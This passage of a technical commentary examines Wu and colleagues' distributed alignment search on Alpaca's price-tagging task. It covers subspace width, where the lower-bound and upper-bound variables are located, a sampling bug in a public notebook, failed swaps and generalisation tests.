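Either way, the subspace is wide for a variable that holds one bit, since one coordinate is enough to separate true from false. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used DAS in *pyvene*, a library for interventions on neural networks, to look for another two-valued variable, gender, in a single direction. Pythia-6.9B, a model about as large as Alpaca, had to continue sentences such as "Sarah walked because" with "he" or "she". The search located gender at some layers and positions. A comparison of price with a bound may well be harder to isolate than gender, but a search with the width fixed at 1 would have been a useful test on Alpaca.

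The learned width depends partly on how the search rewards narrow subspaces. The objective in Wu and colleagues' paper has only the cross-entropy loss, but both public notebooks add a penalty equal to the cutoff. The total loss in Wu's tutorial ends at about 0.35, so the code must measure the cutoff as a fraction of the hidden state, because a count of coordinates would run into the hundreds. Narrowing the subspace from half of the hidden state to a tenth lowers the penalty by 0.4. For comparison, the cross-entropy loss is 0.69 when the predicted answer has a 50% probability. The penalty is therefore strong enough to remove many coordinates that help only a little.

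At a site where no swap helps, nothing counteracts the penalty. This seems to have happened in the notebook on voting mechanisms, where Wu and colleagues trained a swap at token 78. The last batch had a loss of 0.12, with 12 of 16 answers right. The four wrong answers alone add at least 0.17 to the average loss, so the penalty must have been negative, which means the cutoff had fallen below zero and left little or nothing to swap. Having so little to swap would also explain why this rotation scored 0.64 at token 75.

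Many cutoffs in the study shrank to zero, which suggests that its runs also used the penalty. The stated objective alone would do little to move the cutoff at a useless site in either direction. If the runs did use the penalty, a stronger one would probably have produced narrower subspaces.

The blurred mask may also have kept the subspaces wide. At a temperature of 50, a subspace with its cutoff at 20 would take at most about 30% of any coordinate from the source, which may be too little to change the answer. Very narrow subspaces become practical only near the end of training, when the temperature is low and few updates remain. The figure of 5 to 10% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the width needed to represent the variable at those sites.

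### What else the subspace might carry

Besides the lower-bound variable, the extra coordinates could hold part of the upper-bound variable, as in the toy network at 30 degrees. Others may be harmless, because their values barely differ between prompts or because later layers don't use them.

A swap can also work through a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Laird (2024), in *Distributed Alignment Search*, gives the example of a network that copies its input $x$, with hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and an output of twice the second number plus the third. The network ignores the first number, and the second is always zero. With a base of 3 and a source of 5, swapping along the direction halfway between the first two axes turns $(3,0,3)$ into $(4,1,3)$. The output is then $2+3=5$, as if the swap had replaced the stored input, but the third number, which normally carries the input, hasn't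 changed. A subspace of several hundred dimensions can contain many such combinations, and IIA alone doesn't reveal them. Laird notes that the developers of DAS reject the term "illusion" for these cases and regard them as a consequence of how networks work.

The most important alternative to the claim about boolean variables is that the subspace contains the price and the lower bound as amounts, which Alpaca compares later. A swap would then bring in both of the source's amounts, and the later comparison would give the source's true or false. If Alpaca takes the price for the upper-bound comparison from somewhere else, every lower-bound swap would have the predicted result. Two amounts to the nearest cent take about 20 bits, so they would easily fit in the subspace.

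Geiger and colleagues found a case like this in BERT, using pairs of sentences that differ in a single word. DAS found a subspace of 256 coordinates that behaved perfectly as a true/false variable for whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". They then fixed that subspace and trained a second rotation inside it to find the identity of one of the words, which reached an IIA of 0.98. The subspace therefore held a "data structure" containing the two words, not a single true/false value. In small networks that judged whether two pairs of objects were alike, the same test scored about 0.51, no better than chance, so those networks did appear to store the result of a comparison.

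This second search could be run on Alpaca by fixing the lower-bound subspace and looking inside it for the price or the bound. Wu and colleagues don't report trying it. Their swaps show that the subspace supplies the information Alpaca uses to determine whether the price is above the lower bound, but Alpaca may not yet have made the comparison at that site.

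## Where in the network the two variables were found

Wu and colleagues found the lower-bound and upper-bound variables just after the price, by about layer 10, and at the end of the prompt in later layers. At the best of these sites, swaps produced the predicted answer about as often as Alpaca answers ordinary prompts correctly. The midpoint and bracket candidates scored lower at every site searched. The search did not cover the instruction, where Alpaca would be most likely to hold either value.

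### The highest scores

| Candidate | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 | 1.14 |
| Two-bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | about 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Bracket | 0.72 | about 0.60 | 0.48 |

The last column rescales each score so that 0 is the random rotation's score and 1 is Alpaca's task accuracy of 0.85. Wu and colleagues treat task accuracy as the usual upper limit on IIA, because a model that often gets the task wrong will also often miss the predicted answer after a swap. They suggest that a swap can occasionally raise IIA above task accuracy by putting the model in a better state.

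Each figure in the table is the highest score among about 90 sites, and each site's score is the best of three seeds. Picking the highest of so many scores inflates the result even if there is nothing to find. At a true IIA of 0.60, chance typically moves a score on 1,000 test pairs by about 0.015, so the highest of 270 such scores would be around 0.64. The midpoint and the bracket scored higher than that. Their swaps had some of the predicted effect, but much less than the candidates require.

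The two-bound candidate's score of 0.86 combines swaps of the lower-bound and upper-bound variables, and the paper gives no separate score for the upper-bound swaps. The sampler in Wu, Du and Pimentel's notebook on voting mechanisms chooses among kinds of swap with equal odds. If the study also used equal numbers of both kinds, upper-bound swaps must have scored at least 0.72 at the best site, since lower-bound swaps cannot score above 1. If lower-bound swaps scored 0.90 there, upper-bound swaps scored 0.82. The evidence for the upper-bound variable is therefore fairly good, but less direct than for the lower-bound variable. Wu and colleagues attribute the two-bound candidate's slightly lower scores to the difficulty of fitting two variables at once.

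### Two groups of high scores

The results form a map with a row for each of the seven layers and a column for each token searched. Position numbers start at 0, so the last of the 82 tokens is at position 81. With LLaMA's tokenizer, which Alpaca uses, the end of the prompt divides as follows:

| Position | Token |
|---|---|
| 69 | Line break before the price (the control) |
| 70–73 | The price: a digit, the decimal point and two more digits |
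| 74 | "dollars" |
| 75 | First line break after the price |
| 76 | Second line break |
| 77–78 | Hash signs that mark a new field |
| 79 | "Response" |
| 80 | Colon |
| 81 | Final line break, after which Alpaca answers |

The lower-bound and two-bound candidates have similar maps, each with two groups of high scores. One group is in the earlier layers, on the side of the map nearest the price. Scores in this group are higher at position 75 than at any earlier position, and the two-bound candidate reaches 0.83 there in layer 10. The other group is in the later layers at the end of the prompt. Between the two groups, scores drop suddenly at positions 76 to 79, which Wu and colleagues call "bridging tokens".

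Wu and colleagues describe the scores elsewhere on these two maps as close to zero. These are the scaled scores that set the maps' colours, so a score near zero corresponds to an IIA of about 0.50, not to a network that is always wrong.

By position 75, a line break, Alpaca has processed the whole price, so it can already have the result of the comparison. It usually has enough information well before that. If the lower bound is 3.50, a price that starts with 7 is above it whatever the remaining digits are. For a price and a bound drawn at random, the first digits differ about nine times in ten, and the first digit of the price is then enough to decide the comparison. The higher scores at position 75 are therefore probably due mostly to further processing rather than to the last digits. This fits Wu and colleagues' observation that the variables are easier to find one or two tokens after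 the price.

They interpret the map to mean that Alpaca first finishes both comparisons around layer 10 at position 75, and later layers then copy the results to the final token, where Alpaca produces its answer. Attention, a step in each layer, makes this copying possible by letting a token take in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens.

A site can contain the variable and still score low, because the score measures whether replacing the value there changes the answer. Suppose the final token reads the comparison from position 75 in layer 12. A swap at position 75 in layer 10 then changes the answer, but the same swap in layer 20 has no effect, even if the hidden state still contains the result. The bridging tokens could likewise hold a copy that no later layer uses. A map of probe accuracy would instead show where the variable can be decoded, whether or not later layers use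 it.

Earlier versions of the paper had the layers in reverse order, an error that Wu and colleagues later corrected. The reversed order would put the scores at position 75 in late layers and those at the end of the prompt in early ones, so the supposed copy would come before the original. The corrected order also fits how Alpaca works. Only the final token's last hidden state determines the answer, so a value at position 75 has to reach that token through later layers, and almost none remain by layer 30. Layer 15 is the middle one of the seven, so reversing the order doesn't move it.

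### The public rerun

Wu's tutorial repeats the lower-bound search at layer 15 and position 80, the colon after "Response". Alpaca's task accuracy on that run's data was 0.92, and the swap reached an IIA of 0.96 on 1,000 held-out pairs. The sampling error for such a score is typically about 0.006.

The tutorial trains a single rotation with a fixed seed, so its score isn't the best of several seeds or sites, although Wu already had the paper's map when he chose the site. The tutorial's IIA exceeds its task accuracy by 0.04, close to the study's gap of 0.05 (0.90 against 0.85). The tutorial's higher IIA may therefore reflect whatever made Alpaca more accurate on the tutorial's prompts.

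The learned subspace at position 80 does not simply carry the source's Yes or No, although that position is close to the point where Alpaca answers. A subspace that did so would score only 0.65 on the notebook's mix of price regions. The learned subspace scored 0.31 higher, a gap far too large to be chance.

The study's maximum of 0.90 rules out the finished-answer explanation less firmly than the tutorial's public rerun does. If the study's test pairs had the same balance as the tutorial's, all its failures could have been on pairs with a base price below its bracket and a source price above its bracket. The swap might then have given the predicted Yes on only a fifth of those pairs, compared with at least two thirds in the tutorial. Both figures are worst cases, and it is unlikely that all the failures were on one kind of pair.

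The rerun also suggests that Alpaca combines the two comparisons, requiring both to be true, after the layer 15 site, at least on most pairs. After a swap at that site, the base's upper bound could still make the answer No, as the two-bound candidate predicts. The tutorial doesn't look for the upper-bound variable, so it cannot show whether that variable is also at position 80 or reaches the final token by another path.

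### What a high score says about location

A learned swap can work at a site that the network hardly uses. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) examined this problem in *Whose Effect Is It?* by comparing learned swaps with whole-state swaps, which replace the entire hidden state at a site with the source's. A whole-state swap involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself passes on from that site.

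They measured how far each swap moved the model's preference from the base's answer towards the source's. If a hidden state is divided into a learned part and the rest, at right angles to each other, the effects approximately add up:

$$\text{effect of the whole} \approx \text{effect of the part} + \text{effect of the rest}$$

A part can have an effect of 5 where the whole has an effect of 3 if the rest has an effect of −2. The part's effect is then higher because it leaves out the rest, which would have pushed the answer back, not because the part represents the variable more cleanly.

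The cross-entropy loss used in Boundless DAS favours such parts, because it always rewards making the intended answer more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS with this loss had a larger effect than swapping the whole state at most sites inside the networks they tested. It even had effects at sites where whole-state swaps had no statistically significant effect. Much of the extra effect came through attention, because a learned swap can make later tokens attend to a site they would otherwise have largely ignored. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the loss, so that the training target was the effect the network itself produces.

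This matters more for where Alpaca's variables are than for whether they exist. A high IIA at layer 15 and position 80 shows that a swap there can control the lower-bound comparison, but not that Alpaca normally takes the result from that site. The theory covers subspaces of any width, but many of Tanyel and Ayvaz's measurements are of single directions, so the size of the excess may differ for Alpaca's much wider subspaces.

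A map showing the effect of replacing the whole state at each site in Alpaca would help, but it would need careful interpretation. If a site holds both variables, replacing its whole state should give the source's answer, while replacing only the lower-bound variable often should not. For example, when the base price is below its bracket and the source price is above, replacing only the lower-bound variable should change the answer to Yes, while replacing the whole state should leave it at No. The two swaps are easier to compare when the base price is below its bracket and the source price is inside, because both should then give Yes. If only the learned swap of the lower-bound variable worked on those pairs, the site would probably not be part of Alpaca's normal route to the answer. Wu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

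### Why the rival candidates remain open

Alpaca has both bounds by position 57, where the upper bound ends, but the search began at position 69. It left out the tokens of the bounds and the 11 tokens after them, where Alpaca could have combined the bounds into a midpoint or a bracket before the price appeared.

A search that starts at the price could miss a variable Alpaca uses, because later tokens can still read the bounds from the instruction, bypassing the site being swapped. Suppose Alpaca stores the bracket at the full stop that ends the instruction, and each later token reads it from there. A swap at the last digit of the price changes at most that token's copy. The tokens after it still read the base's bracket from the full stop, so the answer may well stay the same. The bracket candidate would then score poorly at every site in the search even though Alpaca used the bracket.

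Tanyel and Ayvaz measured an example of information bypassing a swap, using pairs of movie reviews that differed in two words, an adjective and a verb. Swapping the hidden state at either word alone in layer 2 moved the model's answer only about half as far as swapping that layer's hidden states at every token, because the other word's information still came from the base review.

The scores of 0.70 and 0.72 are hard to interpret because the base's and the source's brackets often give the same answer for the base price. If brackets and prices were drawn as in ordinary prompts, the two answers would match about 62% of the time. A bracket swap with no effect would then score 0.62 with a perfect model and about 0.58 with one that is right 85% of the time. Both are close to the baseline of about 0.60 that Wu and colleagues measured with random rotations. A score of 0.72 is roughly halfway between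 that baseline and task accuracy, so it could come from a swap that works on about half of the pairs. Alpaca might also read part of the bracket from the swapped site and the rest from the instruction, or the search might have found another direction that happens to improve the score.

Wu and colleagues point to the shape of the maps as further evidence. The lower-bound and two-bound maps have clear groups of high scores, while on the other two maps every position scores above zero and few stand out. This contrast suggests that the lower-bound and upper-bound variables have particular locations after the price, but a bracket stored in the instruction would also produce a map without clear groups at later tokens. The colour scale may add to the contrast, because the paper describes the bottom of the scale both as the score of a random rotation and as that of a classifier that always gives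 the most frequent answer. If the second description is correct and that classifier scored about 0.50, a swap with no effect would appear above zero everywhere on the other two maps.

The notebook by Wu, Du and Pimentel includes a further check of the bracket candidate, but at the wrong position. It trains the rotation at layer 15 and position 81, which the notebook describes as the best location in the paper, and then applies it at position 75. The resulting IIA of 0.68 is therefore weak evidence about position 81. In the last training batch, where the swap was at the right position, 12 of 16 answers matched the prediction, but 16 pairs are far too few to support a conclusion. The lower-bound rotation that scored 0.64 in the same notebook was also trained at one position and tested at another.

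The bracket candidate and the two-bound candidate can both be true if they describe different stages of one computation. Alpaca could combine the bounds into a bracket in the instruction, use that bracket to compute the two true/false values, and then use those values to answer. Swapping the bracket in the instruction would then have the effect that the bracket candidate predicts, and swapping a true/false value at position 75 would have the effect that the two-bound candidate predicts.

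The midpoint is less natural as an earlier stage because the two comparisons don't need it. But low scores after the price don't show that Alpaca never computes the midpoint. Stanford NLP accepts the general point that the method can rank proposed alignments by IIA but doesn't support firm conclusions about those that fail.

Searching the skipped tokens would have taken less than a day per candidate on the 16 processors that Wu and colleagues used. Eleven positions in seven layers make 77 sites, and running three seeds at each site, at an hour and a half per search, comes to about 350 processor-hours. The search would still miss a bracket spread over several tokens, but it would cover the most obvious places to find one.

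Later work has nevertheless treated the two-bound algorithm as established. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) include a price task as one of five and present the logical AND of the two comparisons as the algorithm identified for it. They say they adopt algorithms that earlier work has proposed and verified. Their prompt is different and asks whether an item costs between two amounts, with values from 0 to 20.

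Huang and colleagues wanted to predict whether a model's answer would be correct, including on altered prompts, such as ones with a lira sign instead of a dollar sign. Their best method checks whether the model has computed the variables that the task requires. On average, it improved on earlier methods by 13.84% on a measure of how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. This result gives some support to looking for such variables. However, the two comparisons can help predict correctness even if the model computes a bracket first, and Huang and colleagues did not test the two-bound algorithm against the midpoint or the bracket.

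### Conflicting values at two sites

Several sites can control the same variable, so Wu, Du and Pimentel designed their notebook to test what Alpaca does when those sites disagree. They applied two rotations together, one trained at position 75 and the other at position 80, both in layer 15. Each swap used a different source prompt. If one source had a price above its lower bound and the other had a price below its lower bound, Alpaca would receive "true" at one site and "false" at the other, and its answer would show which site had more influence.

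They concluded that Alpaca relies on the earlier site, but said more tests were needed to see whether this holds. The printed code doesn't support the conclusion, because its two sources never conflict.

The program first chooses a price region for the first source: below, inside or above its bracket. It then chooses a region for the second source that should give the opposite value, and stores it as `source_extra_region`. But it draws the second price using `source_region`, the first source's region, and never uses `source_extra_region`.

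| Value from the first source | Intended second source | Second source in the printed code |
|---|---|---|
| True (price inside or above) | False (price below) | True (same region as the first) |
| False (price below) | True (price inside or above) | False (same region as the first) |

The two sources always have the same value for the lower-bound variable, even though their bounds and prices differ. For example, the first source might have bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.50, while the second has bounds of 2.00 and 6.00 and a price of 7.50. Both prices are above their lower bounds.

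The program still scores the answers against two opposite labels, one for each position. When both swaps bring in "true" and Alpaca answers Yes, the code counts the answer as correct under the label for position 75 and wrong under the label for position 80. Alpaca would get the same result if it ignored position 75 and used only position 80. The apparent preference for the earlier position comes from the labels, so the notebook doesn't show whether Alpaca actually has one.

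The error is in how the program draws the second source. The mismatched test positions elsewhere in the notebook don't cause it, because the program loads the rotations trained at positions 75 and 80 and applies each at its own position.

Single-site swaps provide some evidence about conflicts between positions. When Wu's tutorial swaps the lower-bound variable at position 80, position 75 keeps the hidden state from the base. Given the notebook's mix of examples, the base and source values differ in a way that should change the answer in 35% of pairs. The IIA of 0.96 means that at most 4% of all pairs failed, so Alpaca followed the value at position 80 in at least 31% of all pairs, or nearly nine-tenths of those where the difference mattered. If position 75 still affected the answer at that stage, position 80 overrode it in these cases.

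That doesn't establish a general preference for the later site either. By layer 15, Alpaca may already have copied the necessary information from position 75, leaving no real conflict between the two positions. The notebook starts from the observation that swaps at position 75 also work well, even though position 80 then keeps the base's value. Perhaps whichever site receives the learned swap determines the output because training has found a direction with an unusually strong effect, as in the cases that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe.

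Using `source_extra_region` to draw the second price would create the intended conflict. Both sites would then receive learned swaps, making the comparison fairer, though one rotation could still be stronger than the other. Repeating the test with several independently trained rotations at each position would show whether any preference comes from Alpaca or only from a particular pair of rotations.

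## Failed swaps and the model's own mistakes

The lower-bound candidate reached an IIA of 0.90 and the two-bound candidate 0.86, so about 10% and 14% of their swaps failed. An IIA of 1 would confirm that a candidate correctly describes part of what Alpaca does. The candidate may be wrong for some prompts, the search may have found an imperfect subspace, or Alpaca may use the algorithm but make mistakes carrying it out.

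Neither candidate could have scored 1 on every possible pair, because both always give the right answer and Alpaca doesn't. For example, when the base and the source are the same prompt, the swap changes nothing, so Alpaca repeats its usual answer, which is sometimes wrong, while the candidate predicts the right one. Wu and colleagues therefore expected only partial support, even with the ideal candidate and a perfect search.

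A candidate that made the same mistakes as Alpaca could reach 1, but Wu and colleagues left modelling its errors to future work. One such candidate might ignore the cents. With a lower bound of 3.50 and a price of 3.80, it would compare 3 with 3 and answer No because the price is not above the bound. It would be wrong on about 10% of prompts, all with prices inside the bracket and less than a dollar from a bound. This is only an illustration, because the paper doesn't report which prices Alpaca gets wrong.

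### Prompts Alpaca gets right and prompts it gets wrong

Wu and colleagues tested the two-bound candidate separately on examples that Alpaca gets right and on 1,000 that it gets wrong. The last column compares each site's IIA with its IIA in the main experiment.

| Test examples | Task accuracy | Highest IIA | Correlation with the main map |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Only those Alpaca gets right | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
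| Only those Alpaca gets wrong | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Removing Alpaca's mistakes raised IIA by only 0.02, and 12% of swaps still failed. If those mistakes had caused most of the failures, IIA should have risen close to 1. Most of the failures must therefore come from something else, either in the candidate or in the learned subspace. So a score close to task accuracy doesn't mean that a candidate is as good as it could be.

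For the examples Alpaca gets wrong, Wu and colleagues point out that 0.71 is far above the task accuracy of 0. They suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts and may narrowly miss the correct answer. But 0 is the wrong baseline, because when Alpaca gets the base wrong, a swap with no effect still counts as a success whenever the candidate predicts a changed answer.

The right baseline depends on which prompt Alpaca got wrong. Each example has a base prompt and a source prompt, and Wu and colleagues don't say whether Alpaca failed on one or both. The table below gives the expected IIA in each case, assuming the mix of price regions in their notebook on voting mechanisms and equal numbers of lower-bound and upper-bound swaps. In the second row, Alpaca uses the two-bound algorithm and the swap works perfectly, but each mistake comes from one comparison being wrong. For prices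 inside the bracket, either comparison is equally likely to be the wrong one.

| | Only the base wrong | Only the source wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap with no effect | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Perfect swap, one faulty comparison per mistake | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

Suppose the base price is inside its bracket, but Alpaca wrongly treats it as below the lower bound and answers No. Swapping in the lower-bound variable from a source whose price is above its lower bound replaces the faulty value, and Alpaca gives the predicted Yes. If the faulty value is in the upper-bound variable instead, the same swap doesn't change it, and the answer stays No.

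If the model answered only the source prompts incorrectly, a score of 0.71 would be weak evidence, because even if every site's true score were 0.65, the best of about 90 sites could reach roughly 0.69 by chance. The task accuracy of 0 suggests that the model answered at least the base prompts incorrectly, which makes 0.35 the more likely baseline. Against that baseline, the learned swaps clearly had an effect on these prompts.

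The score is weaker evidence of how the mistakes arise. If Alpaca got only the base prompts wrong, 0.71 is close to the 0.68 expected from faulty comparisons. If it got both prompts wrong, 0.71 is far above the expected 0.38. Alpaca would then probably have made the right comparisons in many cases and gone wrong later, or had a weak signal that the swap strengthened. The second case fits the idea of a narrow miss better. The probabilities of Yes and No on the prompts Alpaca got wrong would be a more direct test, since they would be nearly equal if it had narrowly missed, but Wu and colleagues don't report them.

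The correlation of 0.84 shows that swaps tend to work at the same sites whether or not Alpaca gets the examples right. This is some evidence for a shared mechanism, but a swap at one of these sites may reset the answer regardless of how Alpaca first reached it. Correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of the scores, so it would stay high even if every score fell by the same amount.

### How IIA can exceed task accuracy

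The lower-bound candidate's IIA is 0.90, higher than Alpaca's task accuracy of 0.85. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a swap can put the model in a better state. For example, Alpaca's value for whether 3.60 is above a bound of 3.50 might be unclear, and a swap from a source with a price of 7.00 could replace it with a clearer "true". But the reverse swap would replace a clear value with an unclear one, so the two effects should roughly cancel unless training favours directions that carry a clear signal.

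The makeup of the test pairs may be a simpler explanation. Wu's tutorial measures task accuracy on ordinary prompts from one function and IIA on swap pairs from another, so the two sets may differ in difficulty.

A faulty comparison is also less likely to make the answer wrong after a swap. On an ordinary prompt, a price close to the lower bound is well below the upper bound, so an error about the lower bound makes the answer wrong. After a swap, the other comparison comes from a different prompt, and if it is false, the answer is No regardless of the faulty comparison's result.

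The table's second row gives an estimate of the effect. Suppose Alpaca answers a share $a$ of prompts correctly, makes mistakes equally often in all three price regions, and errs independently on the base and the source. Then

$$\mathrm{IIA} \approx a^2 + 2a(1-a)\times 0.68 + (1-a)^2 \times 0.38$$

The three terms cover pairs in which Alpaca gets zero, one or two prompts wrong. An accuracy of 0.85 gives an IIA of 0.90, the same as the study's best lower-bound score. An accuracy of 0.92 gives 0.95, close to the 0.96 in Wu's tutorial. Under these assumptions, the swap doesn't need to improve Alpaca's state to produce these scores.

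The close match may be partly luck, since the study's 0.90 is the best of many scores, though the tutorial's 0.96 is not. The formula also can't explain why the two-bound candidate scored only 0.88 on the examples Alpaca gets right. It predicts 1 if both prompts in each pair had to be right, and about 0.95 if only the base prompt did. The paper doesn't report a separate score on these examples for the lower-bound candidate.

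The two explanations make different predictions. If faulty comparisons cause the failures, lower-bound swaps should almost never fail when the base price is above its bracket and the source price is below its own bracket, because both comparisons would have to be wrong. Running Alpaca without a swap on the prompts in the test pairs would also show whether those prompts are easier than ordinary ones.

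### Finding the prompts on which a candidate fails

Li and colleagues developed a way to find the inputs on which a candidate with a partial score holds. They take a sample of inputs and swap between every pair in both directions. Two inputs are connected if both swaps give the predicted answers. They then look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If the classifier works, the division is unlikely to be an accident of the sample.

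Geiger and colleagues used a stricter version in 2021 that required every pair in a group to pass, so a single failed swap could break up an otherwise good group.

In the logic example, "(A and B) or C", the candidate that scored about 0.78 held mainly where "A and B" was false. Li and colleagues therefore made "A and B" a separate variable and found a site where it scored nearly 1. Its score at an earlier site was only partial, so they sorted the inputs again and found A as a separate component. They concluded that the network computes "A and B" and then combines the result with C, rather than computing the equivalent formula "(A or C) and (B or C)".

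The method was also tried on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google. The model read ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and had to say who filled a particular container. The candidate explanation was that the model finds the answer by the position of the relevant sentence. Only 24% of pairs were connected, but the explanation held well for questions about the first three sentences and the last one. Most of the failures involved sentences in the middle.

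In the price-tagging task, prices close to a bound are the most likely cause of failed swaps. To test this, one could take 500 prompts and swap the lower-bound variable between every pair, in both directions, at the site used in Wu's tutorial. The roughly 250,000 swaps would take about three hours at the tutorial's speed. If prompts with a price near the lower bound often failed as sources but not as bases, Alpaca's stored value would probably be unreliable for close comparisons. Li and colleagues' connections combine the two directions, so this test would have to record them separately.

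It would also have to include prompts that Alpaca gets wrong. Li and colleagues exclude these prompts, as Geiger and colleagues did, to separate failures of the candidate from failures at the task. If Alpaca mostly errs on prices close to a bound, this filter would remove many of the prompts that matter most.

The yes-or-no format can also make a lower-bound swap look successful when it has no effect on a model that is always right. If both prompts in a pair have prices above their lower bounds, or both have prices below them, the candidate predicts that swapping changes nothing, so the pair passes. If one price is above its lower bound and the other is below, the pair fails in at least one direction. The method would therefore find two perfect groups, divided by the lower-bound variable itself. About three quarters of ordinary prompts would be in the larger group, so a large group alone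 would not be evidence for the candidate.

### Using different algorithms for different prompts

A network may also use different procedures for different inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether a candidate that passes 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. They divide the inputs among several candidates and treat the result as one combined model. They assign inputs that no candidate explains well to a trivial model, whose only intermediate variable is the final answer. The trivial model always passes on a network that is always right, even though it explains nothing about how the network reaches its answers.

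They therefore judge a combined model by two numbers. One is its IIA, and the other is its strength, the share of inputs that it explains without the trivial model:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs given to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

Requiring a higher IIA usually lowers strength, because more inputs have to go to the trivial model. For each candidate, the program ranks the inputs by how many of their swaps succeed, then adds them to a group in that order while the group's IIA stays above a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest group to its candidate and repeats the process with the remaining inputs.

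Pîslar and colleagues tested combinations of candidates on GPT-2-small after training it to add three numbers and to evaluate short logic formulas. In one logic comparison, no single candidate reached an IIA of 1 on more than half of the inputs, but one combination reached it on 75% and another on 88%. At an IIA threshold of 0.8, single candidates covered all the inputs, so combining them did not increase coverage.

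One could combine the two-bound candidate with the version that ignores cents. The two-bound candidate would cover prices that differ from both bounds in whole dollars, about 80% of ordinary prompts. The version that ignores cents would cover the remaining 20% and predict a wrong answer on about half of them. If the combination passed nearly all swaps, it would explain many of Alpaca's mistakes as well as its correct answers. If the version that ignores cents failed, the trivial model would cover those prompts instead, and the combination's strength would be 0.8. The trivial model would have to predict Alpaca's actual answers, including the wrong ones, to pass every time.

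Researchers would need to choose the groups before the test. Pîslar and colleagues could examine every possible input, 64 for the logic task and 1,000 for addition, but price tagging has about 250 million possible prompts. If a program chose the groups from a sample of successful swaps, some of its choices would reflect chance. Researchers could test a rule based on whole dollars on new prompts.

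Their division also counts only swaps between inputs assigned to the same candidate. For Alpaca, swaps between the groups would be especially useful. For example, a source with a price of 3.80 and a lower bound of 3.50 could supply the lower-bound variable to a base with a price far below its own bracket. The two-bound candidate then predicts Yes, while the one that ignores cents predicts No. Neither Li and colleagues nor Pîslar and colleagues study price tagging, and no published study appears to have run these tests on Alpaca.

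## Whether the result survives new numbers, added text and other answer words

All the scores so far come from prompts with one wording, one layout and one pair of answer words. A subspace several hundred coordinates wide, fitted to 20,000 pairs of such prompts, could depend on any of these. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that a variable may exist only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it. More powerful search methods increase this risk because they can overfit more.

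Wu and colleagues tested whether the result held by changing the prompts after the search had finished. They kept Alpaca's weights frozen, as before, and also froze the learned subspaces.

| Change | Candidate | Search ran on | Test ran on | Task accuracy in the test | Highest IIA before and after the change | Correlation with the main map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | Lower-bound | Bracket 5.49–8.49 | Bracket 2.51–5.51 | 0.95 | 0.94, 0.95 | 0.94 |
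| Added text | Two-bound | Ordinary prompts | Prompts preceded by an irrelevant sentence | 0.84 | 0.86, 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Answer words | Two-bound | Yes and no | True and False | 0.84 | 0.86, 0.83 | 0.87 |

Wu and colleagues report a minimum drop of 1% with the new answer words, but their table shows the highest IIA falling from 0.86 to 0.83. They may have compared IIA with the task accuracy of 0.84, which would give a difference of about 1%. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusions.

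### New numbers

Wu and colleagues ran the lower-bound search again on prompts that all had the bracket 5.49 to 8.49, so that only the price varied. They then applied the same rotation, unchanged, to prompts with the bracket 2.51 to 5.51. The highest IIA equalled Alpaca's task accuracy on both brackets, 0.94 on the first and 0.95 on the second.

Most test brackets in the main experiment were already absent from the training data, since there are about 250,000 permitted brackets and 20,000 training pairs can contain at most 40,000 of them. Training on a single bracket is a harder test because the lower bound never changes during training. If the bound is always 5.49, a subspace that records only whether the price is above 5.49 would do just as well in training as the real lower-bound variable.

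The second bracket separates the two because nearly every price inside it, such as 4.00, is below the lower bound in training and above it in the test. The table below shows some swaps on that bracket. It covers the lower-bound variable, a fixed threshold at 5.49, and two ways a subspace might hold the price itself.

| Base price | Source price | Lower-bound variable | Fixed threshold at 5.49 | Price, used for both comparisons | Price, used only for the lower bound |
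|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 4.00 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1.50 | 7.00 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4.00 | 3.00 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7.00 | 4.00 | No | No | Yes | No |

The fixed-threshold column is based on the assumption that later layers treat the threshold's value as the lower-bound variable, but the threshold would fail under any other reading too. Source prices of 1.00 and 4.00 are both below 5.49, so a subspace that held only the threshold would be the same for both. A base with a price of 1.50 would therefore get the same answer from either source, whereas the lower-bound candidate predicts No from the 1.00 source and Yes from the 4.00 source. Such failures would limit the IIA to at most 0.80 with the mix of price regions in the notebook on voting mechanisms, or about 0.86 if prices were spread evenly over the range. The measured IIA of 0.95 is well above both limits.

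A subspace that holds the price is harder to rule out. If Alpaca used the swapped price for both comparisons, it would give the source's answer, which is often wrong, and just as often on the first bracket as on the second. The score of 0.94 on the first bracket therefore already counts against this explanation. If the search had instead found a direction that tracks the price and whose effect on the answer flips near 5.49, the swap would behave like the fixed threshold and fail on the second bracket.

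The last column of the table, where Alpaca uses the swapped price only for the lower-bound comparison, matches the candidate in every row. It would also match on every other pair, because the base and the source have the same bracket, so using either one's lower bound gives the same result. The new-bracket test therefore can't rule out this version.

The main experiment can distinguish swapping the boolean from swapping only the price, because its base and source usually have different brackets. For example, the base might have bounds of 5.00 and 9.00 and a price of 6.00, while the source has bounds of 1.00 and 5.00 and a price of 3.00. The source price is above its own lower bound, so swapping in that boolean should give Yes. If the swap brought in only the price, Alpaca would compare 3.00 with 5.00 and answer No. The two predictions differ on roughly 11 to 15% of pairs, depending on the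 mix of prices. Only 4% of swaps failed in Wu's tutorial, so his subspace probably doesn't hold the price alone.

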